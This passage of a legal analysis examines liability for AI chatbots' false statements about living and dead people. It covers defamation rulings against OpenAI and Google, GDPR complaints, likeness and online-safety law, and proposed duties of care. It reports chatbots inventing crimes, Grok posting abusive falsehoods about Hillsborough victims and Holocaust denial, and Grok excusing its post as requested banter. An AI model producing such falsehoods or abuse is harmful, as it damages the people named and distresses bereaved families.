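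In Germany, by contrast, a claimant who wants an order to stop a falsehood doesn't have to prove fault. LG München I asked whether Google had caused the violation and whether it might happen again. The judges didn't need to decide whether Google had to check an Overview only after receiving a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice and Google still had not compared the text with its sources. Future claimants in Germany therefore have good reason to complain before they sue.

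The Munich court also gave Google's freedom of speech less weight than it would have given a person's. Some of the statements counted as opinions, which German law protects generously, but an algorithm had generated them, so they did not express anyone's conviction. The court also regarded the Overview mainly as a commercial service. The Delaware judge applied the usual American protection for speech about public figures without asking whether a machine's output deserves it.

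### The user's part

Riehl helped OpenAI's case by persisting despite clear signs that ChatGPT couldn't do what he asked, and he was the only person who received the answer. The search in the Munich case included the word "scam", which invites results about scams. The court didn't think this mattered, because the publishers were complaining about the answer rather than the search.

None of these defamation rulings concerned a user who had asked for abuse, but a case over Grok's football posts would. A user who asks for something vulgar is unlikely to treat the result as research, so xAI could use the reasoning in *Walters* to argue that the user did not believe it. But other readers of a public post may see only the accusation. Asato's case is closer to the football posts because users deliberately asked for the images, but a privacy ruling wouldn't establish how an English court should interpret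 a false sentence.

### Proof of damage

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Starbuck says he has received death threats and fears that people who believe the accusations will attack his family. Adams held that Starbuck's allegations of emotional distress were sufficient for now, even under the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and courts don't presume that a false statement caused harm.

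The German claimants didn't have to prove a financial loss because they wanted court orders rather than money. In England, a claimant in Walters's position would probably fail to meet the serious harm requirement. Inforrm notes that damage is hard to show if the only reader recognised the falsehood. It also suggests that as people rely on AI more, judges may become less willing to assume that users are sceptical.

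### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for what other people post by preventing courts from treating the services as the publisher or speaker of that information. Anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of it, and so can't use this protection.

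An AI company appears to be at least partly responsible for creating what its model generates. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of the Starbuck case with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why the speakers think Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, and OpenAI didn't win *Walters* because of it, so neither judge ruled on the question.

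An AI company would have its best argument when its product quotes another website word for word, because an ordinary search engine does much the same. The argument is weaker when the model summarises several pages, and weaker still when it invents the accusation. Grok's statement about the Hillsborough fans falls in between, because it repeated an old accusation in a new post. American courts often ask whether a company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. xAI could say that the unlawful part came from the police and the newspapers of 1989, but a survivor could answer that none of them wrote Grok's post.

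Section 230 may also protect users who spread a chatbot's falsehood. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's highest court held that it covers individuals who repost other people's statements online. If the AI company is the provider of the information, an American who shares a screenshot accusing a survivor of fraud could argue that the words were someone else's. Users would still be responsible for any accusations they added.

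### *Walters* and the Munich case with a dead subject

American common law gives relatives no claim over a false statement about the dead. Suppose Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise the report on the coach crash that killed Anna Keller, and the summary had included a false claim that she grabbed the steering wheel. If her husband sued in Georgia, he would lose before the judge considered any question about AI. He would still lose if Riehl had believed the claim and published it, or if OpenAI had ignored ten letters containing the accident report.

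If Keller had survived, she would have had a better case than Walters. She would probably have counted as a private individual, so she might have had to prove only that OpenAI was careless. If Riehl had believed the accusation and Keller's employer had dismissed her because of it, she could also have shown damage. OpenAI's warnings might still have defeated her claim, but she could have argued that a reader with no special knowledge of ChatGPT would take a plain answer as fact.

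Keller's husband or daughter could bring the case in Munich. The court's reasons for treating an AI Overview as Google's own statement, and its answers about links, fault and repetition, apply whether or not the subject is alive. But the publishers only had to show that their interests outweighed Google's, while Keller's family would have to meet the higher threshold for the dead. The accusation about the crash may meet it. A false claim that she failed to pay for a magazine subscription almost certainly would not, although a living person could probably have that claim stopped.

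| Obstacle | Caused by | Effect in Georgia | Effect in Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject can't sue | Death | Ends the case | Close relatives can act for her |
| Minor falsehoods don't count | Death | Never considered | Relatives must show a serious attack on her dignity |
| Readers know that AI makes mistakes | AI | Helped to defeat Walters | No defence |
| Nobody at the company knew of the statement | AI | Helped to defeat Walters | Irrelevant to an order, though a prior complaint helps |
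| The answer reached only one person | Mostly AI | Makes damage hard to prove | No need to prove a loss |

Keller's husband would therefore have no claim even if American lawmakers removed every obstacle that comes from AI, by making companies strictly liable and disregarding their disclaimers. If lawmakers let relatives sue but changed nothing else, he would face much the same difficulties as Walters. In Germany, his case would be harder if Google appealed successfully, even if the law on the dead stayed the same, because Google might then have to act only on obvious violations. He would need to send Google the accident report and explain why it ruled Keller out as the cause.

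## What do laws on data, likeness and online safety add?

Laws on data protection, likeness and online safety help survivors more than they help the relatives of the dead. European data protection law can require a company to deal with a false statement about a living person even if nobody else has read it, but it doesn't cover the dead unless a country adds its own rule. Likeness laws often still apply after a person dies, but they protect faces and voices and rarely cover written falsehoods. Britain's online safety law makes platforms act on illegal content, but a false and cruel post about a dead person may be legal.

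### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but Holmen comes from Trondheim, the town in the story, and has three sons. The gap between their ages is close to the one ChatGPT gave, according to noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation that filed a complaint for him.

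Holmen would have had no defamation claim in England if he was the only person who read the answer. He relied instead on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which Norway also applies. Article 5 requires an organisation that handles personal data to keep them accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. Articles 16 and 17 let people request correction or erasure without having to show that anyone else saw the data or that the error damaged their reputation.

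noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It wants an order that OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model to produce accurate results about Holmen, and it suggested a fine. The maximum for breaching the accuracy rule is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

OpenAI warns users that its output may be wrong, which noyb treats as an admission that the company can't comply. In a 2024 joint report on ChatGPT, European data protection authorities concluded that such warnings are useful but don't satisfy the accuracy rule. Warnings therefore count for much less under that rule than they did in Georgia, where they helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit.

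It is less clear what a reasonable step would be. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could only block certain prompts, not correct the data, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking a name would stop true answers as well as false ones. By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. OpenAI could argue that this solved the problem, but a regulator would have to decide whether hiding an error behind search results counts as correcting it.

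No regulator has decided that yet. noyb wanted Norway to handle the complaint, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office employed mostly sales staff and had no real control over the model, but the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending and had recorded no progress since June 2025.

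### Data about the dead

If ChatGPT had invented the same crimes about a dead man, the GDPR would have given nobody a right to complain on his behalf. Recital 27, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law, excludes dead people's personal data but allows each country to make its own rules for that data.

Some information about the dead also concerns the living. If a chatbot claims that Anna Keller's husband drugged her before the coach crash, he can complain about it as data about himself. Their daughter would have a weaker case if the chatbot claimed instead that her mother grabbed the steering wheel. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, so an answer that names the daughter might count as data about her. But a regulator could reasonably reply that the accusation concerns only her mother.

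Several European countries have used the freedom that recital 27 gives them:

| Country | Who can act for a dead person | What they can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Anyone with an interest of their own, the dead person's agent, or someone with family reasons that deserve protection | Most GDPR rights, including correction and erasure |
| Spain | Family, heirs and people the dead person chose | Access, correction and erasure |
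| France | Someone the dead person named, or otherwise the heirs | What the person's instructions provide; heirs can settle the estate, close accounts, object to further use of the data or have the death recorded |
| Denmark | Not spelled out | The GDPR continues to apply for ten years after the death |

The Italian and Spanish rules may be the most useful. Keller's daughter could send the company the accident report and ask it to correct the claim, without proving that anyone meant to lie or that the claim grossly distorted her mother's life. Neither rule expires after a fixed number of years. But relatives have mostly used these rules to recover data. In 2021, for example, a Milan court ordered Apple to help the parents of a dead man get into his account. No published decision seems to apply either rule to a false statement by a chatbot.

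An AI company would probably object that its model has no entry for Anna Keller that anyone could correct. European regulators said in December 2024 that whether a trained model contains personal data must be decided case by case. The objection is less convincing for the model's answers, which contain her name and a claim about her conduct. The right to erasure also has an exception for data needed for free expression, which would protect a historian's book better than an unsourced accusation.

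The French rule mainly deals with the practical consequences of a death. It would fit a case where a chatbot described a dead person as alive, but an heir who wanted to correct an accusation would have to rely on a broad reading of the right to object or to update the data. Denmark's ten-year rule would cover Keller, who died five years before the chatbot accused her, but not anyone who died in 1989.

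Similarly, Article 49 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise.

### Copies of faces and voices

Many American states let heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's identity, a power often called a post-mortem right of publicity. In California it lasts 70 years after death. It originally covered advertising and merchandise, but since January 2025 it has also covered digital replicas of the dead in films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings. Heirs can claim at least $10,000 for an unauthorised replica. The law exempts news, criticism, satire and most biographical works, but a documentary can lose its exemption if its makers intend to pass off a replica as an authentic recording.

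Most disaster victims' families would have difficulty using California's law. It protects a dead person only if their name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. A family could qualify if the disaster made their relative famous, but few companies would pay to use the face of a victim like Anna Keller. Heirs also have to register with the state before they can recover damages.

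New York protects people for 40 years after their death if they lived in the state when they died. Its rules on digital replicas concern performers, so they would do little for an ordinary victim. The state strengthened the requirement for heirs' consent in December 2025.

The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in April 2025, would protect everyone's face and voice, whether or not they had commercial value. The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it for up to 70 years in total, but only if they were still using the person's voice or likeness publicly, which a bereaved family normally wouldn't be.

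Denmark's government proposed a simpler rule in 2025. Its amendment to the Copyright Act would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, until 50 years after their death. Satire and social criticism would be exempt unless they amounted to seriously harmful misinformation. Under this proposal, Keller's family could object to a fake video of her grabbing the steering wheel, even though she was never famous.

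In China, the Civil Code lets relatives sue over misuse of a dead person's likeness, and it forbids falsifying someone's likeness with information technology. Rules in force since 2023 require AI services to remind users to get consent from the person whose face or voice they are editing. Draft rules on digital humans, published by the internet regulator in April 2026, would require consent and clear labels. The dead can't consent, so relatives will probably have to keep relying on the Civil Code.

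All of these laws would treat a fake video of Keller differently from a written accusation. The NO FAKES bill, for instance, defines a replica as a highly realistic representation of a voice or visual likeness. California also protects names, but mainly against use on products and in advertising, and a chatbot's answer to a question about a crash is neither a product nor an advertisement.

Likeness laws leave out text for a practical reason. Lawmakers can forbid unauthorised copies of a person's face without preventing anyone from writing about that person. If heirs could control every sentence that named a dead relative, they would have far more power over historians than any of the rejected proposals on libelling the dead would have given them. Likeness laws also depend more on consent than on truth, so a family may be able to stop an accurate reconstruction of a victim's last minutes but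 be unable to stop a false paragraph about the victim.

### Labels under the EU AI Act

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required any business or public body that makes a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, but it does not require consent. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic.

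"Existing persons" probably means real people, living or dead, as opposed to fictional ones. The word "existing" also applies to events, and if it meant "still existing", the rule would not cover a fake video of a crash that happened five years ago, which is an obvious example of what the rule is for. The German version of the Act, which has the same legal force, uses a word that means "real". Even if the phrase covers only living people, a fake video of Keller in the coach would probably need a label because it resembles a real event.

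The duty also doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so whoever made the image of red paint on the Bondi survivor's face may well have been exempt. A labelled video stays online, and someone who shares a screenshot of it can crop the label out.

Under a separate rule in the Act, anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule would do little about posts like the ones on Hillsborough, because they appeared under Grok's name and readers already knew an AI had written them.

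### The Grok posts and the Online Safety Act

The *Online Safety Act 2023*, Britain's main law on harmful online content, applied to Grok's football posts of March 2026 because they appeared on X. The Act defines illegal content as content that amounts to certain criminal offences. It lists the most serious as "priority" offences, and platforms must take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering content that amounts to one. Most other offences count only if the victim or intended victim is an individual. Platforms must take down both kinds of illegal content swiftly once they know about it.

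Libel is no longer a crime in England, so a post isn't illegal under the Act merely because it is false and damaging. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), the communications regulator's advice to platforms, states that content is also not illegal merely because it is "offensive, shocking or disturbing", and that humour in poor taste can be lawful even if it hurts the people it is about.

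The government's technology department said that chatbots through which users share content "must prevent illegal content including hatred and abusive material". This is accurate only for hatred and abuse that amount to a crime. Grok generated the claim that the Liverpool post was not hate speech because football fans aren't a protected group. This was roughly right, since English law on stirring up hatred covers race, religion and sexual orientation, but other offences don't depend on the victim's group.

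MPs questioned X on Monday 9 March, the day after it removed some of the posts. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons foreign affairs committee, asked Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, what the company had done. He acknowledged "some unacceptable responses" and said engineers were working to prevent a repeat, according to Carroll (2026), in *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*. He also said that X had dealt with the posts under its own policies. Because platforms can ban more than the law requires, this was not an admission that the posts were illegal.

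Ofcom knew about the posts and reminded companies that they must reduce the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly. But it judges whether a platform's systems are adequate and doesn't rule on individual posts. Ofcom (2026) said that it "is not a censor" in January, when it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images. A Hillsborough family could therefore complain to Ofcom about the posts but couldn't expect it to order their removal.

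### Crimes that such posts could amount to

According to Ofcom, a platform needs only reasonable grounds, not proof beyond reasonable doubt, to infer that a post is illegal. It must have grounds to infer that someone did the forbidden act with the required state of mind and had no defence. A chatbot can't commit a crime, so when a bot posts content, the platform must consider the person who controls the bot. The guidance describes bots as tools that people program for a "specific or predefined task", which fits an automated weather forecast much better than Grok. The person in control of the Liverpool post could be the user who chose the subject and tone, or someone at xAI, who had probably never seen the prompt.

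Section 5 of the Public Order Act 1986, a priority offence, is probably the best fit for the Hillsborough post. It prohibits threatening or abusive words that are likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress to someone who sees them. The words don't have to target a particular person, so it doesn't matter that the people they insult are dead. The person responsible must have intended the words to be abusive or known that they might be. A user who asked for something vulgar and added "don't hold back" would find that hard to deny.

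Prosecutors have used this law against "tragedy chanting", in which football supporters mock fatal disasters. At the 2023 FA Cup final, a Manchester United supporter wore a shirt reading "97 Not Enough", a reference to the Hillsborough dead. He pleaded guilty to displaying abusive writing, and the court fined him £1,000 and banned him from matches for four years. Sky News reported that when a user raised such prosecutions, Grok's reply treated its own post as different because it was an exaggerated answer to a request for banter. Asking for banter isn't a defence in itself, but a lawyer for the user could argue that people who hadn't gone looking for the post were less likely to be distressed by it than people at a stadium, who can't easily avoid a shirt or a chant.

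Section 5 punishes abuse, whether or not it is true. If Grok politely answers a neutral question by saying that Liverpool fans caused the deaths, the reply probably isn't abusive enough to be a crime, though it may do more damage than an abusive one because readers are more likely to believe it.

Another possibility is section 127 of the Communications Act 2003, which prohibits grossly offensive messages on public networks. The sender must at least recognise that the message may be grossly offensive. In 2022 a man received a suspended prison sentence for sharing a video of a burning model of Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. The section 127 offence isn't a priority offence, and Ofcom's detailed guidance on it focuses on images of torture and extreme cruelty. Harassment is a priority offence, but a single post would not be enough because harassment requires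 repeated conduct, such as that for which Martin and Eve Hibbert sued Richard Hall.

Only one recent offence directly concerns falsehood. Section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since January 2024, makes it a crime to send, without a reasonable excuse, a message that the sender knows to be false and intends to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to see it. The false statement can be about anybody, living or dead, because the law protects the people who see the message. The sender doesn't have to intend harm to any particular reader.

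Grok's post about Diogo Jota comes closer to this offence than its Hillsborough post. Reason (2026) reported that a user asked Grok to "vulgarly roast the brother killer Diogo Jota", and that Grok's reply accused Jota of murdering his brother. The brothers had died together in a car crash, and the user, who made the accusation first, presumably knew it was false. The law also covers a person who "causes" a message to be sent, which could include someone who prompts a chatbot to post in public. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the user meant to cause real psychological harm to readers such as the family, rather than just amuse friends.

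The user who asked about Hillsborough supplied only a subject and a tone, and may have believed the old police story. If so, the user committed no crime under section 179, which doesn't cover honest mistakes.

The companies are better protected than the users. Under section 182, the provider of an internet service doesn't count as the sender of messages that pass through it. This clearly covers X as a platform. xAI might argue that it also covers a chatbot developer, although Grok wrote the message as well as transmitting it. Even if that argument failed, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at xAI knew about the post and meant it to hurt people. The offence covers acts done abroad only if they are done by residents of England, Wales or Northern Ireland or by companies formed there.

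Ofcom expects platforms to find it difficult to apply section 179 from the content alone, because a post seldom shows what its author knew or intended. A relative's complaint, with supporting evidence, would help show that the claim is false, but not that the author knew this or intended harm.

### Ofcom's investigation and the new powers over chatbots

Ofcom's investigation into X began in January, two months before the disaster posts, and concerned sexualised images and pornography. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) doesn't mention Hillsborough or any other football disaster. Some coverage gave the impression that Ofcom had opened a case about the posts. The news aggregator Briefly, for example, described X as under investigation for spreading false information about Hillsborough.

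On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X. It stopped examining X's duties to protect children from pornography, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, but continued to examine its duties on illegal content. Ofcom has not found that X broke the law. If it provisionally concludes that X did, the company can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom could in principle use the football posts as evidence about X's systems, but only if it first decided that the posts were illegal.

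On the same day, Ofcom (2026) published an update on X's handling of suspected hate and terror content, about which X had made commitments in May. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), X met its targets for reviewing users' reports more quickly, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X removed illegal material. Faster reviews would help a Hillsborough family only if X classed their report as one about hate or terror.

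Ofcom had already said in February that its investigation didn't include xAI, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content with each other or that search the web. A chatbot that does neither is generally outside the Act unless it produces pornography.

Ministers have been trying to close this gap since February 2026. In March, the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to supply chatbots that produce certain content, but the government preferred to extend existing regulation, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). When asked in Parliament about enforcement over Grok, the minister Kanishka Narayan said this was for Ofcom alone and pointed to the government's amendment, as Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026) records. That amendment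 became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that it lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can generate AI content.

The government hasn't yet used the power. A consultation on how to use it opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. The regulations could cover image, video and audio generators and AI agents as well as chatbots, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

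The change would make little difference to the falsehoods about the dead. The football posts appeared on X, which the Act already covers. If a standalone chatbot blamed Keller for the crash in a private answer, it would come under Ofcom's supervision only if the answer was illegal, and in Britain it probably isn't. The new power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit priority offences, so it doesn't create a duty to be accurate.

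### The European Union and Grok's Holocaust denial

The EU's Digital Services Act gives relatives somewhat more help. Platforms must provide a way to report illegal content and must act on valid reports, but what counts as illegal depends partly on each country's law. If a post on a social network falsely blamed Keller for the crash and grossly distorted her life, her husband could report it as unlawful in Germany, though the same post might be lawful in Ireland.

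The largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as human dignity, even if no single post is illegal. By contrast, the British government dropped its planned duties on legal but harmful content for adults in 2022. A regulator could therefore ask X how it handles AI-generated lies about disasters under the wider duty, though nobody has established whether "dignity" here includes that of the dead. The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X in January 2026. It concerns sexualised images and the use of Grok to recommend posts, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026).

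France has gone further by including an AI falsehood in a criminal investigation. In November 2025, Grok generated a French-language post with the false claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus, not for mass murder. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation into X, and two human rights groups filed complaints. Investigators searched X's Paris office in February 2026 and summoned Elon Musk for questioning. X denies any wrongdoing.

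Denying the Nazis' crimes against humanity has been a crime in France since 1990, punishable by up to one year in prison and a €45,000 fine. Prosecutors can act without a complaint from a victim's family, and groups that defend the memory of deported people can join the case. The ordinary offence of defaming the dead, by contrast, requires intent to harm living heirs. A false statement about more than a million murdered people is therefore easier to prosecute than one about Anna Keller.

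Prosecutors still need to connect the denial to a person or company. The law was written for people who choose their words, and a defence lawyer would argue that nobody at X or xAI chose these words. Prosecutors could answer that the companies built and operated the account, much as the Hamburg court held in the Campact case. But that court was deciding whether to stop a statement, and a criminal court would normally require proof of intent. If the post stayed up after employees had read the complaints, evidence of what they did next could matter more than how the model produced it.

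Many other European countries punish Holocaust denial, and some of their laws cover other genocides. Britain has no such offence, though in 2018 a court convicted a woman under section 127 for posting grossly offensive songs that mocked the Holocaust. No equivalent law anywhere in Europe covers stadium crushes or coach crashes. Parliaments could extend denial laws to them, but they would first have to choose which official findings nobody may dispute. The Hillsborough families spent more than twenty years disputing the original inquest verdicts, which were also official findings.

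## What duty of care should developers owe?

Developers should owe relatives a duty at least to act on well-supported complaints, and probably also to take inexpensive precautions before anyone complains. Writers with very different views of AI liability already accept some version of the first duty when the falsehood is about a living person. Extending it to relatives would need new law in Britain and the United States, where a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others) rarely covers distress alone.

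### From warnings to strict liability

The most lenient proposals protect a company that warns its users. Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, argue that some hallucinations are unavoidable and that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for them. Courts would treat a company as a distributor, like a bookshop, if it told users how common hallucinations are and kept search records for a limited time. American law holds a distributor liable only if it knew or had reason to know that it was distributing a libel. The records would help claimants, who often can't show who read a falsehood. Robby Starbuck, for example, had to ask Google's AI how many people had seen the claims about him.

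Law professor Eugene Volokh thinks warnings do little to settle developers' responsibility. In *Large Libel Models*, an extract from his 2023 article published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that a user who accepts a disclaimer can't waive someone else's rights. Anna Keller's daughter never agreed to a disclaimer. A label might work if it told readers that the text was fiction, but AI companies advertise their chatbots as generally reliable. One counterargument is that people should treat a chatbot's answer as a starting point and check it before they act. Volokh concedes that this argument has force, but says many users will stop at the first answer.

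Volokh's proposal makes companies liable after notice, because a company cannot know whom its model will libel until one of those people complains. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes a "notice-and-blocking" system in which staff check the complaint and add the false assertion to a table, and a filter compares new answers with the table before users see them. The filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless sentences, so the company would only have to take reasonable steps. A company that did nothing after a complaint would resemble the newspaper in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), whose staff never listened to tapes that might have disproved their story.

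Volokh leans toward not requiring a company to investigate when a credible source made the accusation and its subject disputes it. That exception works badly for the Hillsborough post. It could excuse the company because the police and a national newspaper did make the false accusation. Holding companies liable only after they receive notice also doesn't address false answers that no relative sees.

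Some defenders of AI companies would accept a similar rule. An article in *The Journal, Fall 2025* (2025), published by the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, proposes immunity by default, which a provider would lose if it failed to correct a falsehood within a reasonable time after notice. Two partners at White & Case, a law firm that advises companies, warn in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) that courts will probably see inaction after notice as evidence of recklessness.

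Liability for negligent design would apply before anyone complains. Volokh asked ChatGPT for American law professors with criminal convictions, and it named one who had supposedly faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more detail, it withdrew the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests that if a follow-up question can expose such an error, a company could have its software recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. The software could also remove the quotation marks from any quotation it can't find.

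Jane Bambauer, another law professor, first asks whether a company owes any duty at all. In *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of Bambauer's 2023 article, James writes that Bambauer thinks courts should begin by treating AI output like Google search results or mass media. Most relatives would then get no compensation, because courts seldom make publishers pay for careless information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeal court rejected claims by two people who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms.

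Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, contrasts Bambauer's approach with Nina Brown's proposal to treat chatbot defamation as the result of a defective product. The two approaches can be similar in practice, because many American courts ask whether a safer design was reasonably available. True strict liability would go further and make the company pay for every harmful falsehood, however careful it had been.

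A safe harbour works the other way, by protecting any company that follows set practices. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would protect developers that publish certain documents about their models, but only when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the models. England's Defamation Act 2013 is a closer precedent. It gives website operators a defence over a user's post if they handle complaints by a set procedure, whose first deadline is 48 hours. The procedure relies on contacting the person who wrote the post, so it would need redesigning for a chatbot.

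### The gap for relatives in negligence law

Recent American scholarship has moved towards negligence, but mainly for physical injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence over strict liability, partly because it takes account of benefits to people other than the company and its customers, but he accepts that it leaves serious gaps. American courts recognise a duty to avoid causing emotional distress only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone sees a close relative killed. A New Jersey court held that a restaurant owed no such duty to vegetarians who had eaten meat in its food.

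One of the exceptions concerns the dead. An undertaker who mishandles a body can owe the family damages for their distress, as a Washington state court held in 1907. A lawyer for Keller's daughter could argue that a company that answers questions about her mother's death has also taken on a task that families are bound to care about. The analogy is attractive but weak, because the undertaker had an agreement about the burial, while the AI company has promised the family nothing.

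Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. (A tort is a civil wrong for which someone can sue.) This would help survivors more than relatives. A human who falsely blames Keller for the crash commits no tort against her under the common law, and usually none against her daughter either, so a duty modelled on human wrongs would leave the same gap.

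He would also let a claimant take a case to a jury by showing that a model had plainly malfunctioned, without further evidence of carelessness. A survivor whom a chatbot falsely accused of killing people might then succeed without the kind of evidence Mark Walters lacked.

The main American reform project won't close the gap soon. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement of Torts, began work on AI liability in 2024, and that work is still in draft. The institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* limits the project to bodily injury and property damage, and leaves defamation and privacy to other projects. Neither this project nor defamation law covers a lie that distresses a dead woman's family, because the lie injures nobody physically and its subject can't be defamed. In Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026), the project's reporters, Ramakrishnan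 and Mark Geistfeld of New York University, discussed topics including testing, monitoring and the division of liability between developers, deployers and users. The project's conclusions on these topics could still influence cases about speech.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on AI liability in 2026. It isn't law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on other technologies. The taskforce concluded that existing law can resolve most disputes about AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that strict product liability typically applies only to AI inside a physical product. A company may be liable for negligent misstatement or defamation if it adopted, authorised or held out the AI's statements as its own. Neither claim helps a relative whom the AI's statement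 doesn't mention and who hasn't lost anything by relying on it.

### Could a relative use the EU's product liability law?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Companies may argue about whether an updated version of an older chatbot counts as a new product.

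Suppose Keller's daughter lives in Germany and asks a newly released chatbot how her mother died. It tells her that her mother grabbed the steering wheel and killed eleven people, and the daughter becomes ill. She would face several obstacles if she sued the developer.

The first question is whether a false answer comes from a "product" at all. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) confirms that AI systems are products, even when people use them over the internet, but its recitals exclude information. A developer could therefore argue that its software worked properly and only the information was wrong. It could cite the 2021 *Krone* case, in which a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

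MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* reports the response that *Krone* was a much simpler case about a newspaper, whereas an AI model could be a component of a product. The distinction seems reasonable, since the chatbot's software produced the falsehood, unlike the newspaper's paper and ink, which only carried the text.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) also distinguishes between giving users software as a tool and using software to provide them with a service. The institute, an independent body of lawyers, thinks a companion chatbot would clearly be a product. A summary above search results looks more like a service, though a claimant could still argue that the software behind it was defective. The EU's highest court will have to decide how to draw the distinction.

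The directive also covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, which the recitals describe as medically certified harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. Ordinary grief, anger and anxiety fall below that threshold. Damage to reputation isn't covered, and neither is a breach of privacy by itself. Some countries also compensate "indirect victims", who suffer because somebody else was injured, but the daughter would have to claim for her own illness because the chatbot hasn't injured her mother in any way the directive recognises.

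Then she would have to show that the chatbot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Prominent warnings would weaken her case, but the court would also consider foreseeable use, which would help her because people obviously ask chatbots about deaths in their families. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, though the company can try to rebut either presumption. Causation would probably be the hardest thing to prove, because she was already bereaved and a doctor might be unable to separate the effect of one false answer from that of the crash.

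The company also couldn't use its terms of service to exclude liability, and its liability wouldn't shrink even if a third party had contributed to the damage. The second rule could help her if a stranger had asked the AI for the accusation and sent it to her.

The directive can help a relative who has a diagnosed illness and good medical evidence that the falsehood caused or worsened it, but not one who is only distressed or who wants the record corrected. Both could still use national laws such as Germany's protection of the dead, which the directive leaves in place.

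### A negligence calculation

American courts sometimes explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

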